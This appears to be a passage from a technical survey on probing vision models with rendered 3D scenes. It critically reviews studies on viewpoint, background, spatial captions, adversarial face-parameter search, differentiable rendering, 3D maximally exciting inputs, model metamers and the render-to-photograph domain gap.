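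In the best-known case study, Leclerc and colleagues made a heatmap of a mug. The renderer can output which point on an object's surface appears at each pixel, so they could colour each point on the mug by ResNet-18's accuracy on the views that show it. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, which suggested that ResNet-18 was partly relying on the drink.

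One test rendered a mug filled with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, using only viewpoints that show the inside. ResNet-18 gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" and "pill bottle".

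The 20.7% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. A viewpoint counts as unstable if a single mixture changes the label, so testing more mixtures can only lower the percentage of stable viewpoints. ResNet-18 also recognised this mug in only 13% of easy views, so many of the changes may be from one wrong label to another. The shift towards "coffee mug" when the mug contains coffee is better evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether ResNet-18 responds to coffee itself or to any dark disc inside a rim. Rendering the mug with black paint in it would test this.

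### Predictable changes in an embedding

The PUG team used PUG: Animals to study equivariance, which means that changing a factor moves the embedding in a predictable way, whatever the object. They measured it for nine vision-language models from 2021 to 2023, including five versions of CLIP. For a change of background, the method has four steps:

1. Take two images that differ only in the background, such as a penguin in a village square and the same penguin in a restaurant. Subtract the first embedding from the second.
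2. Do the same for another animal, such as a cat, with the same two backgrounds.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Average over many pairs of samples and all changes of background.

If $z^i_k$ is the embedding of sample $i$ on background $k$, steps 1 to 3 are

$$v^i_{k\to l}=z^i_l-z^i_k,\qquad \mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{v^i_{k\to l}\cdot v^j_{k\to l}}{\lVert v^i_{k\to l}\rVert\,\lVert v^j_{k\to l}\rVert}$$

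The same calculation works for captions. It can also compare the change in an image's embedding with the change in the embedding of its caption. These are the 2023 averages:

| Factor | Between images | Between captions | Image and its caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Texture | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Image equivariance was also close to zero for camera yaw. The high values for captions may partly reflect their wording, since they all follow one template and differ by only a few words.

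The background's large area could explain much of the 0.78. If the embedding were just the list of raw pixel values, replacing the village square with the restaurant would change the pixels around the penguin in exactly the same way as those around the cat. If each animal covers a fifth of the image and the change is equally strong everywhere else, the cosine between the two changes is 1 when the animals cover the same pixels and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when they cover entirely different pixels. Raw pixels would therefore score between 0.75 and 1, ignoring changes in the light on the animals.

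Raw pixels would score much lower for size, because enlarging an animal mainly changes pixels on it and near its outline, and these changes depend on its shape and colours. The order of the three image results is thus roughly what one would expect from the pixels alone. The models may still have learned something about backgrounds, but showing this would require repeating the measurement on raw pixels and on an untrained network, or changing only a patch of background as large as the animal.

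Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, connect this kind of geometry to accuracy. They ask whether an embedding is a sum of separate parts, for example

$$z\approx u_{\text{animal}}+u_{\text{background}}+u_{\text{size}}$$

This is the same additive split as for a single unit's responses, with vectors in place of numbers. If it held exactly, a given change in a factor would add the same vector to every image's embedding, and the cosine above would be 1. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model's embeddings let linear classifiers handle every unseen combination, they must have this additive structure, with the directions for different factors at right angles. The proof assumes idealised conditions, including that each factor has only two values.

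The embeddings of real models are only partly additive. On PUG: Animals, Uselis and colleagues found that among models like CLIP and its successor SigLIP, those with more additive embeddings were also more accurate across combinations of factors. This is a correlation, and better models might simply tend to have more additive embeddings. We also can't infer anything about single units from it, because rotating the axes would leave the additive structure intact.

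The PUG paper tested new backgrounds and combinations more directly, by training a ResNet50 on part of PUG: Animals. After training on 50 backgrounds, the model recognised 80% of animals on the other 14. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the rest was much lower. Surprisingly, accuracy also fell when the training images showed some of the animals on every background. This may be because a background that appears in training with only ten animals becomes evidence for those ten. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because textures offer the same shortcut and the extra combinations helped there.

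### Left and right in PUG: SPAR

In 2023, the PUG team ran the two-caption version of PUG: SPAR on ten vision-language models. When the wrong caption swapped the animals on the left and right, the models chose the correct one 53–56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With a single animal on the left or right, they scored 47–52%. None of the ten was clearly better than chance on that test, because with 640 images a guessing model's score would typically vary by about two points. A few models did better at telling top from bottom, scoring up to 67% with a single animal.

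Further training on rendered scenes barely helped CLIP. The PUG team used about 200,000 scenes with captions describing positions and attributes. CLIP's score on PUG: SPAR stayed at about 50% for scenes with one animal and 54% for scenes with two. Its average on ARO, a caption test that uses photographs, rose from 57% to 65%. However, ARO is easier than PUG: SPAR to pass without understanding the image, because some of its wrong captions are absurd, such as "the grass eating the horse".

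The ten models did little better when the wrong caption swapped the animals' colours or textures, scoring 50–57%. Yet CLIP's image embedding does record which animal has which colour or texture, as Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) show in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They confirmed that CLIP chose between the two captions at chance level, with 51% accuracy. They then trained a linear classifier for each animal, called a probe, to predict the animal's colour or texture from the image embedding alone. On combinations that were not in its training data, the probe was right 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

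In PUG: SPAR, though, the blue animal is always on the left, so a probe could succeed by detecting the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore built PUG: SPARE, in which attributes and positions vary independently. CLIP's accuracy at choosing captions stayed at 50%, while the probes still reached 95%, compared with 12% for guessing. The image embedding contains the information, but CLIP doesn't use it when comparing the image with the caption.

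They also repaired the comparison without changing CLIP's image or text encoder. CLIP normally scores a caption by the similarity between the two embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues first multiplied the text embedding by a learned matrix $A$:

$$\text{score}=f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot A\,f_{\text{text}}(t)$$

With this matrix, accuracy on new images in PUG: SPARE rose from 50% to 94%. Someone who saw only the original scores might have searched the image encoder for a missing or broken unit.

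The probe results also need some caution, because a probe can extract more than the encoder was trained to represent. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a control encoder to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and probes on its image embeddings still reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP. The main experiments also concern colour and texture, so they don't explain the failure on left and right.

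More recent models, many of which combine an image encoder with a large language model, still make similar mistakes. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used entirely synthetic images to test position, movement and rotation. People were almost perfect on every task, while the models reached human level only on the two simplest. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of". These scores are far above those of the 2023 models, but the images and questions differ from PUG: SPAR's, so the scores don't measure progress on that test.

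### Rotated objects and human viewers

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 everyday objects upright and at unusual angles, without a background. For each image, people and models chose between two labels. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, while people with unlimited time scored 98.0% and 98.9%. Unlike the sweeps in PUG: ImageNet, this comparison has a clear baseline, so rotation must account for the classifiers' drop.

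Vision-language models from 2024 varied widely on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. So by 2024 it was no longer true in general that AI fails on unusual poses.

The choice of images made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another classifier, EfficientNet, which had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated images. For those 45, they used EfficientNet's mistaken answer as the wrong label. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of random poses, and on a set with that proportion of failures the classifiers would average about 76% (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2), still far below the human score.

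People also struggled when they had little time. When they saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, close to the classifiers' average. Ollikka and colleagues then asked whether people and networks failed on the same images. They used a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

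Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers with 70% accuracy each would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5.

By this measure, the networks' errors resembled each other more than they resembled people's. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't imply that two systems recognise objects in the same way. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on details and people on overall structure, based on examples such as a stretcher that the networks labelled a matchstick. They acknowledge that testing this would require changing texture and structure separately, which renders make possible.

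### Distance and darkness

Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, used Blender to place one person in a desert, an open field or a ship wharf. They varied the distance, the light and the position of the camera, then asked models whether a person was visible. At the greatest distance, 23 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high. Some of the results from September 2026 are:

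| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Night, average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95.1 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 75.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 52.4 |

The first four columns give accuracy in per cent. YOLO11x is an object detector, and the others are vision-language models. Distance and darkness both reduced accuracy for most models. In daylight, the detector's accuracy fell more with distance than any other model's.

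Gemma-3-4b may not be the most robust model, despite its high accuracy, because its night-time macro-F1 (last column) is low. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on "person" and "no person" images. If 90% of the images show a visible person, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 90% and a macro-F1 of only 47%. Gemma-3-4b's night-time results are similar, so its perfect daytime accuracy may come from a tendency to answer "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less accurate at 5.4 metres at night but much better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

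Some of the models' apparent errors at night may be errors in the labels. Every person counts as visible by day, but some are too dark to make out at night. Yee and colleagues used a program trained on human judgements to decide which ones, and it was about 90% accurate.

Yee and colleagues pointed the camera at the person from eight directions and four heights. Their published scores average over these viewpoints, so they don't show whether a model fails mainly when the person is seen from behind or from above. All the models they tested have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

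A model that barely reacts to a factor isn't necessarily robust to it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied simulated scenes for models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Changing the background had surprisingly little effect, and changing the lighting had little effect on several models. A model that made no use of its camera images would give the same result, much as a unit that never responds has a flat tuning curve. For lighting, at least, the camera setup explains part of the result, since models without a camera on the robot's wrist were much more vulnerable to lighting changes.

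## How algorithms search scene parameters for failures and peak responses

Most of the experimenters described so far chose their scenes before testing the model. This works for a few factors, but a human face has dozens, such as nose length, jaw shape and skin tone. If a face has 30 parameters and each takes only two values, there are 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion possible faces. Rendering them all on 64 GPUs, at one image per second on each, would take 194 days, and with 62 parameters it would take over two billion years.

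Random sampling works better when a scene has many parameters. A thousand random faces give an equally good estimate of a network's failure rate whether each face has three parameters or 62. But if the network fails on one face in a thousand, the sample has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Random sampling can miss a unit's peak response just as easily.

A search algorithm uses the responses recorded so far to choose the next scenes. It needs a score that changes gradually, such as a class score, because a plain "right" or "wrong" doesn't show which direction leads towards a failure. Anyone can confirm a failure found this way by rendering the scene again, but the chosen scenes aren't a fair sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

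### Faces that a network fails to match

*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) searched for synthetic people whom a face verification network fails to match across two pictures. Such a network turns each picture into an embedding and counts two pictures as the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold (0.298 for the main network). The heads came from FLAME, a 3D head model based on 3,800 scans, in which a list of numbers sets the shape. A second model supplied the skin. Each test compared frontal and profile views of the same head, so a similarity below the threshold was a mistake.

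The search keeps a bell-shaped cloud of candidate faces in parameter space. It draws K faces from the cloud, renders them and computes a loss for each, which is high when the similarity is low. If the similarity for any face is below the threshold, the search stops. Otherwise it moves the centre of the cloud and draws again, for up to 200 iterations. In the language of reinforcement learning, the cloud is a Gaussian policy:

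$$\pi(\rho)=\mathcal N(\mu,\;0.05\,I)$$

Here ρ is the list of face parameters and μ is the centre, which the search learns. The variance stays fixed at 0.05, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22 in every parameter. The REINFORCE rule, a standard method from 1992, gives the direction in which to move the centre:

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-\beta)\,\nabla_\mu\log\pi(\rho_k)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k-\beta)\,\frac{\rho_k-\mu}{0.05}$$

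$R_k$ is the reward for face k, and β is a baseline such as the average reward. The centre moves towards faces with rewards above β and away from faces with rewards below it. The rule can be applied without knowing how the renderer or the network works.

Ruiz and colleagues write that the reward is the negative of the loss, but it should be the loss itself. Suppose there is a single parameter with μ = 0, and the face at +0.2 has a loss of 0.7 while the face at −0.2 has a loss of 0.5. If the reward is the loss and β = 0.6, then g = +0.4, and the centre moves towards the harder face. If the reward is the negative loss and β = −0.6, then g = −0.4, and the centre moves towards faces that the network matches easily. Similarities fell during their searches, so their program presumably used the correct sign.

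In one experiment, the search controlled 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The network was 99.1% accurate on a standard set of face photographs and correctly matched 99 of 100 random synthetic people. Its reported accuracy was 36% when the search chose the parameters.

Ruiz and colleagues ran the search 100 times, and 64 runs found a failure. The other 36% are runs that found none, not faces that the network matched. Each run could test 200 faces or more, so comparing its success rate with the failure rate for single random faces is unfair. If 1% of random faces are failures, a batch of 200 would contain at least one 87% of the time, which is better than the search's 64%. If only 0.1% are, the figure is 18%, and the search is far better. One failure among 100 random faces is too little data to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

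A larger experiment used 62 parameters: 30 for shape, 30 for texture, and two for turning and tilting the head. It covered four networks, trained with a loss function called ArcFace or a similar one called CosFace. These are the results as numbers of failures instead of accuracies:

| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform random faces | Failures in 1,000 Gaussian random faces | Random optimization: runs with a failure (of 100) | Policy search: runs with a failure (of 100) |
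|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAM-ResNet50, ArcFace | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| CBAM-ResNet50, CosFace | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| SE-CBAM-ResNet50, ArcFace | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

For the network in the first row, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, and uniform random sampling found one in 1,000 samples. That makes the search about four times as efficient per iteration, or less if an iteration renders more than one face. But the comparison is uncertain because a single random failure is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, which includes the search's 0.41%.

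Gaussian random sampling did even better than the search by this measure, with a failure rate of 0.7%. It drew each parameter from a bell curve whose standard deviation was half the width of the allowed range, so about a third of the values would fall outside that range. Whether or not Ruiz and colleagues then clipped those values, the faces were more extreme than uniform random ones, so the result isn't directly comparable with the search's. Still, it suggests that much of the search's success could come from simply moving away from average faces.

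The comparison with random optimization, which takes random steps through parameter space, favours the search more clearly. In 100 runs against the same network, it found 7 failures where the policy search found 51. The average similarity was 0.41 for random optimization and 0.28 for the policy search, compared with 0.77 for uniform random faces. (The text describes this as an increase in similarity, but the table shows a fall.)

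The faces that fooled the networks often had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, or differences between the left and right sides. One shape parameter tucks in the jaw and another makes the head bulge, and both changes show mainly in profile. Ruiz and colleagues found that their searches rarely ended at average values of these two parameters. They point out that this doesn't prove average values are safe, and suggest repeating the search with both parameters confined to that range. A one-factor sweep that starts at a failing face and brings each parameter back to average would also show which parameters matter.

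They don't report testing people on the same pairs, so it isn't clear how many of these failures are specific to networks. With photographs, they checked only head pose, using networks trained without faces turned to one side.

### From one failure to a region of failures

Ruiz and colleagues suspected that failures form connected regions instead of isolated points. To map a region, they adapted flood fill, the algorithm behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs. It starts from one failing face and lays a grid over the parameter space around it. With n parameters, each grid point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter. The algorithm renders and tests the failing face's neighbours. If one also fails, the algorithm adds it to the region and tests its neighbours too. It stops when every neighbour of the region has passed.

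This saves time because the algorithm never renders faces far from the region. But the number of grid points in the region still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A region five steps wide in each of 62 parameters contains 5⁶² ≈ 2 × 10⁴³ grid points. The experiment therefore varied only one shape parameter and one texture parameter, and compared a frontal face with a profile whose jaw was open.

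Only one of the four networks, CBAM-ResNet50 with ArcFace, had a failure region in this two-parameter slice. This confirms that such regions can exist, but one example is weak evidence that failures usually form them. MobileNet's similarities stayed far above the threshold throughout the slice, yet 42 of its 100 searches over all 62 parameters found a failure. A network can therefore pass every scene in a complete grid and still fail when other parameters change.

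A map of a slice shows what share of its grid points fail, which a single failure can't show. But flood fill can only find failures connected to its starting point, and a coarse grid can make two failure regions look like one if only a narrow strip of successes separates them.

### Moving a camera around an object

Ma and colleagues used the same kind of Gaussian policy in 2026 to test Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images. The policy chooses a camera position around a target object, and their simulator, LychSim, renders the view together with the object's true outline. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the area that they cover together:

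$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 if the two don't overlap. The policy then moves towards views with a lower IoU.

Ma and colleagues show that Segment Anything failed on some views of common objects in simple scenes. But they give no success rate and no comparison with random viewpoints, so one can't tell how much the search helped.

A grid of camera positions might have been the better choice for this problem. If the camera always points at the object, two angles and a distance describe the camera's position. Sampling both angles every 10° at five distances would take about 36 × 18 × 5 = 3,240 images and would show the share of views on which the model fails. A search becomes worthwhile when the lights, the surroundings and the object's shape also vary.

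An algorithm that minimizes the IoU will also favor views in which little of the object is visible, for example because something blocks the camera, unless the experimenter excludes such views.

### Evolution strategies and restarts

Sampling from a round cloud of fixed size is slow when several parameters have to change together, for example when a camera has to come closer as it rises. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adapts the size and shape of the cloud. In each generation, it draws a few candidates, ranks them by score, moves the centre towards the best ones, and stretches the cloud in directions that have recently improved the score.

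Galella and colleagues used CMA-ES to check that classifiers could recognise their meshes. The search varied all nine scene parameters to maximise the log-probability of the correct class. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the median mesh needed only seven generations. That is 42 renders with the six candidates per generation they report, or 70 with the ten given by the formula they cite. Even a coarse grid search over the same parameters would take thousands of renders.

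The search ran up to ten times per mesh, each time from a different random starting scene. With ViT-B/16, it found a recognisable view on the first run for 2,159 of the 2,618 meshes, and on a later run for another 446. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no such view exists. A common reason for failure is a local optimum, a scene that every small change makes worse although a better scene exists further away.

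Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES to find classifier errors. They trained networks on about half a million renders of objects from 11 categories, with the camera and lights drawn at random from fixed ranges. They then started from an image that a network classified correctly and searched nearby scenes, within the training ranges, for one it misclassified.

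Changing the camera parameters led the convolutional network ResNet18 to make a mistake for 71% of the starting images, with an average change of only 1.83% of the parameters' range. Changing the lights led to mistakes for 42% of images, with an average change of 6.52%. Transformers made mistakes for about 85% of images when the camera moved.

Madan and colleagues are right that these mistakes don't come from unfamiliar scenes, because the networks had trained on the same range of views and lights. But ResNet18 was only 75% accurate on random images from this range, so it is less surprising that most correct images have a mistake nearby than it would be for a network with 99% accuracy.

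Finding out which parameters usually cause failures requires a sample that wasn't guided by a search algorithm. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found no clear pattern. Galella and colleagues found one by running regressions on their 5,000 scenes per mesh. In all 20 classifiers they tested, the camera's distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors of how far the correct class scored above the highest-scoring other class.

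The training images could explain why the two results differ. The half-million renders covered every direction about equally. The 20 classifiers were trained on ImageNet photographs, which Galella and colleagues suggest include too few examples of the distances and elevations at which the classifiers failed.

### Gradients through a renderer

All of these searches treat the renderer as a black box and use only its output. This is impractical when the search has to shape an object freely. A mesh with 16,000 points has 48,000 coordinates, and random changes to them will almost never produce a useful shape.

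A differentiable renderer also computes how the image changes with each scene parameter. The chain rule then links the scene to the unit:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta_j}=\sum_p\frac{\partial r}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial\theta_j}$$

Here r is the unit's response, $I_p$ is the value of pixel p and $\theta_j$ is a scene parameter. The network supplies the first factor and the renderer supplies the second. A single backward pass through both gives the derivative for every parameter, so the search knows at each step how to move all 48,000 coordinates. (PyTorch3D, in which Ruiz and colleagues rendered their faces, can compute such gradients too, but they designed their method for simulators that can't.)

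Edges make this difficult. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes the two main ways to render a mesh. Rasterization projects its triangles onto the image and keeps the nearest surface at each pixel, while ray tracing follows rays through the scene to find the visible surface. In both cases, a point in the image shows one surface or another, not a blend of the two.

Suppose a black object covers the left part of a pixel, up to position p on a scale from 0 to 1, and a white wall fills the rest. The pixel's brightness is 1 − p, so its derivative with respect to p is −1. But a renderer usually estimates brightness from a few sample points, each on either the object or the wall. A tiny shift of the edge normally crosses none of these points, so the estimated derivative is 0 and gives the search no direction for moving the edge.

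Some rasterizers solve this by approximating the missing derivative or by changing how they draw edges. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) uses Mitsuba 3, a ray-tracing renderer that places extra samples near edges and adds their contribution separately. Game engines don't normally provide gradients, but *UNDREAM* (Phute et al., 2025) connects a photorealistic simulator built on Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer.

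### A mesh that excites a model neuron

A maximally exciting input (MEI) is an image or scene optimized to drive one unit as strongly as possible. Researchers usually optimize pixels, which mixes an object's shape with its lighting and texture. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) optimized a mesh instead. Their units came from a network that predicts the responses of neurons in monkey V4, so the results describe a model of these neurons.

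The search starts with a flat sheet or a sphere, seen by a fixed camera against a plain grey background, with a light near the camera. It moves the mesh's points to minimize

$$\mathcal L=-f(R(M))+\lambda_{\text{lap}}\mathcal L_{\text{lap}}+\lambda_{\text{edge}}\mathcal L_{\text{edge}}+\lambda_{\text{area}}\mathcal L_{\text{area}}+\lambda_{\text{arap}}\mathcal L_{\text{arap}}$$

where M is the mesh, R the renderer and f the model neuron. The minus sign turns a strong response into a low loss. The other four terms are penalties (regularizers) that keep the mesh from crumpling, and the λs set their weights:

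| Penalty | What it averages | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal L_{\text{lap}}$ | squared distance of each point from the mean of its neighbours | keeps the surface smooth |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{edge}}$ | squared difference between each edge's length and the mean length | prevents stretching |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{area}}$ | squared difference between each triangle's area and the mean area | prevents triangles from collapsing |
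| $\mathcal L_{\text{arap}}$ | squared length of the part of each edge perpendicular to its original direction | prevents edges from turning |

The points don't move independently either. Each one acts as a control point that pulls its neighbours along, with a strength that falls off as a bell curve with distance:

$$\Delta v=\sum_k \delta_k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-c_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

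Here $c_k$ is the location of control point k, and the search learns its offset $\delta_k$ and its reach $\sigma_k$. Elumalai and colleagues also scale every image to the same overall contrast, or norm, so the search can't raise the response by increasing the contrast.

The final shape therefore depends on the penalties as well as the neuron. $\mathcal L_{\text{arap}}$ penalizes even rotating the whole mesh without changing its shape, because every edge changes direction. This favours solutions that resemble the starting sheet or sphere.

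Elumalai and colleagues tested the method on two artificial cells known to respond best to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. A simple cell responds only if the light and dark stripes are in particular places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. The search had no texture to use, so it had to create the stripes by shaping and shading the surface. It recovered the Gabor pattern for the simple cell and brought both cells close to their maximum response. For the complex cell, different starting points led to stripes in different positions, so repeated searches can reveal an invariance that one search alone would not show.

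Elumalai and colleagues then applied the method to V4 neurons that they selected by hand because their pixel MEIs looked like shapes. The resulting 3D MEIs resembled the pixel MEIs but produced weaker responses. They attribute the weaker responses to the lack of texture, since many V4 neurons respond to both texture and shape.

That is plausible, but some gap is unavoidable. Every render is also an image, so at the same contrast the best render can't produce a stronger response than the best image. The penalties, the fixed camera and light, and local optima could all widen the gap. Letting the search also choose a texture, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gap texture explains.

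A 3D MEI can also serve as the baseline for ordinary sweeps. For one neuron, unit 521, Elumalai and colleagues rotated the optimized mesh about two axes and mapped the response at each combination. The response persisted under moderate rotations. With the mesh back in its original pose, they then moved the light over a dome in front of it. The neuron responded most strongly to light from near the front, somewhat towards the upper right. The mesh's curved form was visible at almost every light position, but only some kinds of shading produced a strong response.

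Part of this tuning comes from the method. The search shaped the mesh for one camera angle and a light near the camera, so moving the camera or the light would usually weaken any neuron's response. The skew to the upper right is more informative because it wouldn't be expected from the setup.

As with the solid shapes in Srinath and colleagues' experiment, the neuron may be responding to the shading and not to the curved surface itself. Repeating the whole search with the light on the left would help distinguish the two, because the search should produce a different mesh if the neuron responds to the shading.

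### Different scenes with matching activations

Beilharz and Wallis search for model metamers, physically different scenes that produce matching activations in a model. If a network's activations match for a dragon and for some other shape, then the layer in question ignores whatever distinguishes the two. Their method works as follows:

1. Render the target, such as a dragon, from several camera positions and record the network's activations.
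2. Replace the dragon with a sphere of 16,000 points, and keep the lighting, the surroundings and the material.
3. Render the new scene from one camera and compare its activations with those for the target from the same camera.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the mesh and move its points to reduce the difference.
5. Go through all the cameras in this way up to 500 times, and stop early if nothing improves for 50 rounds.

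From time to time, the program divides the triangles into smaller ones so the mesh can form finer details. To search for a material, it keeps the shape fixed and adjusts properties such as roughness within physically plausible limits. Unlike the rasterizer in *Beyond Pixels*, Mitsuba 3 simulates light bouncing between surfaces and passing through them, which matters most for translucent materials.

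A search like this never matches the activations exactly, so Beilharz and Wallis set a similarity threshold for each target and network. They first ran a baseline search that compared pixels instead of activations, and recorded the highest cosine similarity between the network's activations for the target and for the scenes this search produced. A later search counts as having found a metamer if it reaches at least that similarity.

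They tested six networks with four materials and with 12 combinations of shape and surroundings:

| Network | Materials matched (of 4) | Shapes matched (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 4 | 7 |
| VGG | 4 | 7 |
| DINOv2 | 4 | 0 |
| ResNet50-SIN | 4 | 0 |
| CLIP | 3 | 0 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 1 |

LPIPS uses VGG to measure how similar two images look to people. ResNet50-SIN is a ResNet50 trained on images with altered textures so that it relies more on shape.

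For materials, the published table lists 20 metamers and four failures, which account for all 24 combinations, so the text's count of 21 metamers must be an error. The failures were narrow. ResNet50 missed the standard by 0.003 or less on three materials, and CLIP missed it by 0.02 on one.

The matched materials differ from the targets by design, because the adjustable material has no setting that corresponds exactly to any of them. Materials with different parameters can still look alike, though, and the examples shown look reasonably close to the targets. Nearly identical renders should produce matching activations anyway, so a metamer reveals more about a network when the two scenes look clearly different.

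Shapes were much harder, with 15 metamers in 72 attempts. (The text reports 56 failures, but the table lists 57.) Fourteen of the 15 came from VGG and LPIPS. Both compare activations from several layers, including early ones that preserve fine detail. This probably guides the search better than the single final vector used for the ResNets.

The 57 failures are weak evidence about whether the networks are sensitive to shape. In every case, a mesh that met the standard already existed, because the baseline search's mesh set the standard. For a dog in one of the three surroundings, the search on CLIP's activations stopped at a similarity of 0.69, while the baseline mesh had reached 0.90. The search missed that solution, so it either got stuck in a local optimum or stopped too soon.

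The standard for a match also varies greatly between networks, because "metamer" here means that the search on activations did at least as well as the baseline search on pixels. For the translucent material, CLIP's similarity of 0.71 counts as a match because the baseline was 0.65, although the two sets of activations point about 45° apart, which is far from a true match. ResNet50's similarity of 0.965 for a matt material counts as a failure because the baseline was 0.968.

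For ResNet50, a search meant to recreate a dragon in a garden produced a spiky blob with a similarity of 0.972, just short of the baseline's 0.994. Beilharz and Wallis conclude that "spiky blobs look like dragons to ResNet", although the blob isn't a metamer by their own standard.

A high cosine similarity may also mean less for the ResNets than for other networks. ResNet50-SIN scored 0.998 on almost every shape. For one of the dogs, it reached its best score in the first round, when the mesh was almost certainly unfinished. If nearly any two images score 0.998, the measure can't show whether this network represents shape well, which was one of the questions Beilharz and Wallis hoped to answer.

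The surroundings probably raise the scores as well, because they were visible behind both the target and the new object. Beilharz and Wallis acknowledge that they didn't mask them. For LPIPS, they compared a dragon with 1,000 unrelated objects and found much lower similarities than the search achieved. The same comparison for ResNet50, in the same garden, would show whether the blob's score of 0.972 is higher than most objects would get there.

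## Whether responses to renders predict responses to photographs

A tuning curve measured on a 3D scene describes a unit's response to renders, but most people use vision models on photographs. Renders differ systematically from photographs in ways unrelated to the factor under study, and this difference is called the domain gap. Edges may be too sharp and textures too clean, light bounces between surfaces less than in a real room, and there is often no lens blur or sensor noise. A unit that seems to detect frontal dog heads might be responding to something only rendered fur has, such as a regular pattern that shows best from the front. Controlling the scene more carefully can't rule this out, because both images in every comparison are renders.

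### When a domain gap distorts a tuning curve

A weaker or stronger response to renders than to photographs isn't a problem in itself. Suppose a unit responds with 9 to a rendered dog's head from the front and 1 to the same head in profile, a tuning depth of 0.8. If photographs of the same dog give 6 and 0.67, both responses are a third lower, but the tuning depth is still 0.8. If they give 6 and 5, the tuning depth is only 0.09, and most of the unit's apparent selectivity came from the renders. The image source is effectively another factor, and it causes problems when it interacts with the factor under study, which here is viewpoint.

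Even a constant shift can cause such an interaction if it comes before a nonlinearity. Suppose a unit's values are 5, 4, 2 and 1 for photographs of a head at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and 3 lower for renders. After the network replaces negative values with zero, the values for renders are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The renders then suggest that the unit does not respond to a head turned by 60°, although it responds to photographs of one.

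The most direct test is to build the rendered scenes physically, photograph them, and check whether a unit's responses to the photographs correlate with its responses to the renders. The researchers who have rebuilt scenes this way compared the model's final answers rather than the responses of individual units.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes

Leclerc and colleagues tested 3DB in a real studio room. They modeled the room's geometry and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a high-resolution panorama. Some objects came from a collection that included 3D models, and they bought and scanned the rest. For each object, they picked five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then placed the real object in the same position and photographed it, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view to help line up the shot.

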